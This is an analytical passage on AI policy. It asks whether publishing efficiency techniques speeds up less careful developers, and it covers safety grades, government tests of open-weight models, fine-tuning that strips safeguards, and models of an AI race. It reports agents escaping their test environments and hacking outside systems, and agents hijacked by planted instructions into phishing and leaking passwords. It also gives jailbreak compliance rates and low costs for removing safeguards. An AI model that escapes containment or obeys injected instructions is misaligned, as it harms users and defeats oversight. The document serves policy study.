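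Starting from a particular technique gives a better estimate of the effect of publication. Suppose a follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a published optimiser doubles it. The follower then reaches any given level of performance about 3.3 months (ln 2 / ln 12 years) sooner. If it would have found an equally good optimiser by itself after six months, the benefit of publication ends then, except for what the follower achieved in the meantime. If the leaders adopt the same optimiser, their advantage in effective compute doesn't change.

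On these assumptions, one excellent technique saves a developer a few months at most, and an ordinary one saves weeks. A whole literature could have a much larger effect, because a developer without it would need the people, time and compute to rediscover dozens of techniques.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. When a closed model becomes able to find and exploit software flaws, defenders can use it to find those flaws first. Once an open-weight model can do the same, its developer can't monitor users, ban attackers or withdraw the model. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the recent lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

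In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a new ability first appearing in a few expensive models and many people having it. The ability spreads as it becomes cheaper to reproduce (the access effect). She argues that stopping this spread permanently would require very intrusive controls, and that governments should use the time to make society more resilient. On her view, delaying a technique by a few months could be worthwhile even if it was certain to spread, if somebody used those months well.

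If the window is 4 to 7 months, a published technique that let open-weight developers catch up one month sooner would shorten it by between a seventh and a quarter. The window can be longer than the release lag, because a laboratory that gives defenders access to a model two months before releasing it adds those two months. Open-weight developers can also give defenders early access. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

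After defenders find a flaw, however, they still have to get the fix to users. Projects such as Firefox publish their code, so attackers can see a fix before users get it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who repairs a flaw slowly may therefore help attackers find it.

Some people think it is nearly too late to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious users.

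Others object that the time mostly helps defenders who have access to the best models. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models for cyber work, and that nobody drawing up such a list can anticipate who will be attacked next. It argues that open models may be the only realistic way for most countries and companies to defend themselves in the near term. Open models are also cheaper. A long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital without access to the closed models gets new tools at the same time as its attackers, so a longer lag protects it only if the approved organisations use the time to fix the software it relies on.

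## Are the developers who gain less careful

Bostrom's argument for withholding depends on some of the developers who catch up being less careful than the leaders. Several organisations now compare developers' safety practices, and the leaders usually do better. But most of these comparisons cover only a few large companies, and some depend heavily on what those companies choose to publish.

### Safety grades for nine companies

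The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The newest edition, published in July, covers 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects employees who report safety problems. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies.

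Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, each expert covering the areas they knew best. They judged every company against a fixed standard, not against its competitors, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. An F counts as 0 and an A+ as 4.3, and the overall score is the average across the six areas. The table shows the overall score and the grades in three areas.

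| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
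| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The top three companies average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75. Nationality makes almost no difference among the six, since the three Chinese companies average 0.74 and Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77.

The gap is especially wide in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities. The top three document their testing methods, pay people to find weaknesses, and let outside organisations test models before release. Four of the others gave the reviewers almost nothing to assess. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

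Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not, though Z.ai and Mistral had pledged to develop one when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies without a framework got a little credit for signing commitments of this kind, but one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic".

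The followers don't seem to be catching up by this measure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the previous edition, reported that the top performers were widening the gap. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, while the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. OpenAI's grade also fell, from C+ to C.

### What the grades miss

A company that did careful work but published nothing about it would get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Four of the nine companies, all of them followers, didn't return its survey, and returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for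 a ban on developing superintelligence, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute's campaign.

One of the six areas, information sharing, is explicitly about openness. Leaving it out doesn't narrow the gap. The top three companies' letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.1, and the remaining companies' average about 0.4. But grades in those areas also depend on disclosure. The grades for current harms probably depend on it least, because they draw on how models perform in standard safety tests and on harm the companies' products have reportedly done. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- for current harms, just below the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they got an F for risk assessment. They may test more than they publish, or their models may behave fairly well without much testing.

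The current-harms grades are based partly on lawsuits over suicides and sexual images of children. These harms are serious, but they indicate little about how a company would handle a model that could help make a weapon. Companies with hundreds of millions of users also have more opportunities to cause this kind of harm.

The institute also couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. The comparison therefore leaves out one of the most important parts of being careful.

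The index has no grades for Moonshot, one of the closest followers, or for any university or public consortium. The six graded followers are large, well-known companies, so their average can't be applied to everyone who benefits from cheaper training.

Newer measures test models' behaviour directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports on another project, which found large differences in how leading models behave as agents carrying out tasks on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests avoid the problem of disclosure, but they can't show whether a company would delay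 a dangerous model or how well it guards its research.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Two of the tests directly concern safeguards.

In one test, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment, and the evaluators planted malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's passwords.

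In the other test, the evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. R1-0528 answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap might have been smaller with another jailbreak if the American companies had already trained their models to resist this one and DeepSeek hadn't.

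CAISI isn't neutral. The Secretary of Commerce presented its DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include ensuring American dominance of international standards. But it also publishes results that favour Chinese companies. In 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than the most competitive American alternative on five of seven benchmarks.

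CAISI's evaluations of Moonshot's models contain less information about how careful the developer is. The December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability, political censorship and downloads, but has no results on safeguards. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. That matters to many users, but a model's level of political censorship doesn't show how careful its developer was about weapons.

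UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, or from attacking a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

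The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 was less capable than the leading models and complied with requests to help with attacks, but they don't measure how much better the leading models' safeguards were. Weak safeguards do less damage on a less capable model, and Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on about 20 of 41 tasks.

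### Better safeguards on GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, because in its safeguard tests the American models had the same protections as their public versions. GLM-5.2's results were mixed, but much better than DeepSeek's had been.

The evaluators tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, choosing the most effective one for each kind of task, and never succeeded. They then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

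It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. But when they gave it 10 exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused. On sensitive questions about biology, it answered less often than other Chinese models but more often, and in more detail, than American ones.

These tests differ from the ones CAISI gave DeepSeek in 2025, so comparing the results can't measure progress precisely. They do show that a company behind the frontier can train an open-weight model to refuse many harmful requests. Z.ai itself had published no results on safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so the tests give some support to the suspicion that the *AI Safety Index* underrates companies that publish little.

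The evaluators ran the model from its downloaded weights, without the extra filters a company can add to its online service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, and the developer can't improve the safeguards on copies people already have, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out.

### Does care rise with ability?

A developer whose models can't do anything very dangerous has little reason to spend months on safeguards. Some followers may therefore become more careful as their models improve, and Z.ai is the best example so far.

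On 14 August 2026 the company announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. It said it would release them in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before.

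Z.ai had good reason to be cautious. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. The American and British institutes had measured GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, at 24%.

NIST records that Z.ai released the weights two weeks after the announcement. A month later, Anthropic published its own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but the gap is large and consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 freely helped to write exploits.

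Comparing two developers when their models reached a similar level can be fairer to the weaker one than comparing them on the same date. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model able to write sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai reached roughly the same ability four months later, waited two weeks, and then let anyone download the model. Z.ai was more careful than before, but less careful than Anthropic had been at the same stage.

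By August, though, defenders had already had four months to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview could find, so a second model with similar abilities was less of a shock. Z.ai also argued that small security teams and developers of free software needed these tools, and it promised to check selected open-source projects for flaws. A developer that had thought hard about the risks could still release a model quickly for those reasons.

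Other followers provide less evidence that care rises with ability. Meta published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth to fourth in the *AI Safety Index*, but DeepSeek's and xAI's grades both dropped from D to F. Evidence collection for the index ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or delayed GLM-5.3, so the next edition should better show whether Z.ai has changed.

### Agents that escaped from their tests

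The leading companies had some of the most alarming failures of 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could write exploits, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the breach, which became public in July. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, so an open-weight model from a company with a D- for safety helped deal with a failure at one of the top three.

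Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprint of a *Wired* article, mentions cases at both companies in which agents escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. Independent researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment.

A company that runs dangerous tests needs very strong containment, and these two didn't have it. The best models are also the most likely to escape, so the same mistake in setting up a test can do more damage at a leading company than at a follower. This complicates the idea that a technique is safer if only the leaders have it, because if they use it to train a more capable agent, that agent will also be harder to contain.

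But the incidents don't show that the leaders are less careful than the followers. Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities, which several followers may hardly do, and both told the public what had happened. The absence of similar reports from DeepSeek or Mistral could mean that they contain their agents better, that their agents are less capable, or that nobody noticed or reported an escape.

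Release tests also miss much of what happens inside a company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The index found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. No company scored above a D+ for preparing to control far more capable AI.

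### Which developers the laws apply to

The top three companies and Meta have also weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. New laws could offset some of the difference between careful and careless developers, but the American ones apply mainly to the largest companies.

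California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

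A revenue threshold can leave out a capable follower. CAISI reports that Z.ai was worth $65 billion in July 2026 but had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would first exceed $500 million in 2028.

Compute thresholds exempt some other developers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it requires developers to publish a framework only if they also have more than $500 million in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4% of the threshold compute. More efficient training will let followers build more capable models while staying below the threshold, unless legislators lower it.

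The EU's AI Act has a wider reach, applying to companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU, whatever their revenue. Its strictest duties normally begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the European Commission can also designate a smaller model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The fixed sum could hurt a small company more, because €15 million would be over a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, for example.

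Which companies have published frameworks fits the reach of the American laws fairly well. All five companies with one are American, and they published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral, which is French, had no published framework when the index closed, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began two months later.

Chinese developers must follow Chinese law, which combines binding national rules with local regulations and voluntary technical standards. The reviewers attributed the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to this regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own efforts. They criticised all three for leaving plans for highly advanced AI entirely to the government. For a safety assessment, though, whether a precaution works may matter more than whether the company chose it or the state required it.

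A law can also apply to a company without covering the dangerous activity. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed escapes. But The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to this kind of testing because it exempts research.

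### How closely care follows position

The three companies with the best safety grades are also among the strongest developers. In government tests, the American closed models also resisted misuse and hijacking better than the Chinese models that CAISI compared them with. Below the top three, safety grades and strength are much less closely linked. For example, xAI has far more computing power than Z.ai but scored lower. Keeping a technique secret could therefore hold back a rich, careless company as well as poorer ones.

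Some careful developers start out behind the leading companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI already had GPT-3, and Anthropic now has the highest safety grade. A policy that kept all trailing developers from catching up would have held Anthropic back too. Universities and public consortia also gain from cheaper training. The Swiss consortium published its model's training data, so outsiders can examine it, while the leading companies keep theirs secret.

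But these groups have much less money, so they are unlikely to be the next to reach a dangerous ability. The developers closest behind the leaders are mostly companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. The evidence that they are less careful than the top three is fairly good for testing and safeguards, weak for security because outsiders can see little of it, and mixed for willingness to delay. So for the next few years, a technique that helps followers reach the frontier sooner will probably help less careful developers more often than not.

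## Cheap fine-tuning and the safeguards of open models

The developers compared so far all train models themselves. But some efficiency techniques cut the cost of modifying an existing model. These help a much larger group, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use them, including people who could never afford to train one.

### How fine-tuning became cheap

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular task better or behaves differently. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own medical notes. Developers use the same method to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

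Fine-tuning originally meant adjusting all of a model's parameters. This takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts. Parameter-efficient methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of new ones. The best known is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which builds the correction to a large grid of parameters by multiplying two thin grids. A grid with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries. Two thin grids of 10,000 by 10 and 10 by 10,000 have 200,000 in total, so the computer has 500 times fewer numbers to train.

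Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about such methods in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They reported that LoRA had cut the number of parameters to train for GPT-3 about 10,000-fold, apparently without making the result worse. Combining LoRA with lower numerical precision cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. They also saw benefits, because cheap fine-tuning lets researchers with little money study how models work and lets volunteers adapt a model to a language that its developer would never have served.

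### Why late safeguards don't last

Teaching a model to refuse a request changes how it responds but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder and more expensive.

Researchers have tried to design late safeguards that survive further training. In their own tests, these defences often appear to withstand thousands of examples or more. But when other researchers tested such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the model). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes better resistance to tampering among its research goals.

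Developers also can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be unsafe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues note that the company couldn't have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

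### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns something dangerous, later training has to teach it from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Before training, a program searched the text for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. One version of the filter removed all the remaining documents, while another used a small AI model to judge some of them and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

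The team used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well as before on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of further training on biology text related to the questions, more than ten times as much as the late safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, so someone adapting the model for a harmless purpose wouldn't weaken this protection by accident.

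A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Adding a late safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied information. Filtering also seems to work better for precise scientific knowledge than for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

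Undoing the filter is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attempt at about $50, compared with the roughly $32,000 calculated earlier for training a model of this size. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle, since anyone who can do a hundred can probably do thousands. They suspect that finding good training material would be a bigger one. The harmless material and tests behind their experiment cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But nobody has yet measured how much the need for such material would slow an attacker down.

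### Newer safeguards

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. Restoring the lost ability also cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, assuming access to suitable data and the skill to use it.

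In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed documents from the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting text of that kind. They chose medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained without any filter. Compared with filtering alone, the method tripled this amount for a model with 113 million parameters and increased it 20-fold for one with about a billion.

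The trend is encouraging because leading open models are hundreds of times larger. But the absolute amounts are tiny. The billion-parameter model needed about 2.1 million tokens, which one chip could process in roughly half a minute by the usual rule of thumb. Filtering alone lasted only 0.1 million tokens. These figures aren't comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different subject and measure. On medical questions, the new method's advantage over a more precise filter had disappeared by the end of the longest test.

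Another approach is to collect dangerous knowledge in one part of a model and remove that part before release. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, whose separate groups of parameters handle different tokens. During training, the model sends text on dangerous subjects mainly to certain groups. The developer then cuts those groups out of the public version and keeps a complete version for approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also looks for ways to control access to dangerous abilities through pretraining. Researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of separation only in small models.

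Publishing an efficiency technique can help people build safeguards as well as undo them. One of the safeguards above relies on the mixture-of-experts design, and Glarou and Jaggi trained their models with Muon.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing a model, a developer can also try to find out what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and over a million dollars to spend on computing, who could modify gpt-oss extensively but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

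The team then acted as attackers, using OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of the model that no longer refused harmful requests and were trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

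In biology, the modified model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two did about equally well on average. The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, which remained worse than o3's. In simulated attacks on computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Many of the modified model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

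OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the test and agreed the model hadn't reached the High level. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI released the weights.

The test was much more informative than checking how often the original model refused, but it couldn't rule out a better attack. Wallace and colleagues had limited training material and used fairly simple tools. OpenAI had removed or reduced some of the biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, with no obvious effect on its biology scores. That result differs from those in *Deep Ignorance*, which suggests that the details of a filter matter a great deal.

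Comparing a model with those already available can also make a series of releases look safer than it is, because many small increases in danger could add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. Their results apply to a model from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it this way before release.

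### Modifying a model and training one

The cost of modifying a model should be kept separate from the cost of training one. Even with a million dollars, OpenAI's hypothetical attacker needed the company to release the weights. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 costs millions, but anyone can download its weights.

Releasing a model's weights helps an attacker remove its safeguards far more than publishing a better fine-tuning technique does. Once the weights are public, fine-tuning is often already cheap. If a published technique halved the $50 cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker would save $25. If the developer had kept the weights private, the attacker would have had to train a model or find another one to download.

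Techniques that make training cheaper still have an indirect effect, because they help more developers build capable models, and some of those developers will release the weights. A careful developer that publishes such a technique might therefore help a less careful one produce a model that thousands of people can modify.

Developers have to take most precautions before they release the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend judging a model by the most dangerous version an attacker could make from it, and treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The framework, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, cites Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights as an example of staged access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also supports staged releases and help for defenders,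 and describes research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

### Does cheaper modification create more attackers?

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that cheaper fine-tuning helps both attackers and the people trying to stop them, but they expected attackers to gain more overall. For example, if a fine-tuned model can coach people through some of the difficulties of a chemical attack, a few who had thought an attack not quite worth the effort will decide to try. Chan and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 didn't seem useful for such an attack, and that attackers might struggle to find suitable training data.

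Their argument gives a good reason to expect more attackers, but it doesn't show how many more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and is mainly concerned with highly motivated attackers. However, users without the skill may not need it. Tse and colleagues note that one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such models are already available. Making the modification cheaper therefore changes very little for people who only want a model that doesn't refuse.

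Memory-saving techniques could matter more for the largest models, which take expensive hardware and considerable skill to modify. Storing the trillion parameters of a model like Kimi K2 at 16 bits each takes 2 terabytes, filling 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits each, the parameters would fit on seven chips. Training needs more memory than this, but such techniques could let a small group modify a model that only a well-funded one could handle before.

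An attacker with an unusual aim might also find that nobody has shared a suitable model. They would then have to collect specialised training material, and faster training doesn't make that easier. Chan and colleagues thought AI-generated examples might eventually make it easier. If they are right, publishing a better way to produce training data could help attackers more than publishing a faster way to train.

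Better safeguards would also make the cost of fine-tuning more important. A safeguard that takes 20 times as much training to undo gives no extra protection if fine-tuning becomes 20 times cheaper. At today's costs of $50 or $80, making fine-tuning cheaper hardly matters. But if a safeguard cost $1 million to undo, a technique that made fine-tuning ten times cheaper would reduce that to $100,000, which many more people could afford.

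## What a narrower lead does to the leaders' care

Publishing a technique could make AI more dangerous even if no careless developer used it, because leading developers may cut their own testing for fear of losing if the technique brings rivals closer. Bostrom's argument for withholding depends partly on this claim, which is hard to check directly because nobody can rerun a race with a longer lead. Economists and philosophers have instead built mathematical models of such races. The models lead to different conclusions about publication, mostly because they differ in what developers can choose and what they share.

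### A race where safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that several later papers build on. Several developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

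A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Developers don't mind who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. They all have the same values and none is careless by nature, so any risk they take comes from the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The simplest case to follow is the one where everybody knows everybody's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the next developer by Δ and chooses safety level s. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the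 follower then gets 1 − e. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.6 gives a 40% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% risk. These percentages depend on the assumption that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster, so they aren't forecasts.

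The lead and the safety level are measured in the same unit, so a lead of 1 is just enough for complete safety. In Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six months, a two-month lead would be a third of a unit. If a third of the work gave a third of the protection, the risk with e = 1 would be 67%.

A leader's care depends as much on enmity as on the lead. When enmity (e) is 0.5, a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety, but a lead of 0.3 leaves a 40% risk. When e is 0.25, either lead is enough. Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, so publication could make a leader less careful by narrowing the lead and more careful by reducing enmity. If it halved both, the leader would be as careful as before. Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate how much sharing would reduce enmity.

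### What developers know about their rivals

In one of the model's two other cases, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n developers then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning. If one developer lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has raised the risk of ruining its own success by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

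In the other case, each developer knows only its own capability. A developer with capability c then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker developers take more risk.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| Number of developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
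| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If they are private, a disaster requires a weak winner, which can happen only if every developer is weak. When capabilities vary widely, that is less likely than two strong developers being close together. When they vary less, private knowledge can be the riskier condition. For example, with two developers, e = 0.5 and a capability range of 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

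Adding developers usually increases the risk, but this too has an exception. When knowledge is private, e = 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 10, going from two developers to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a weak winner becomes very unlikely.

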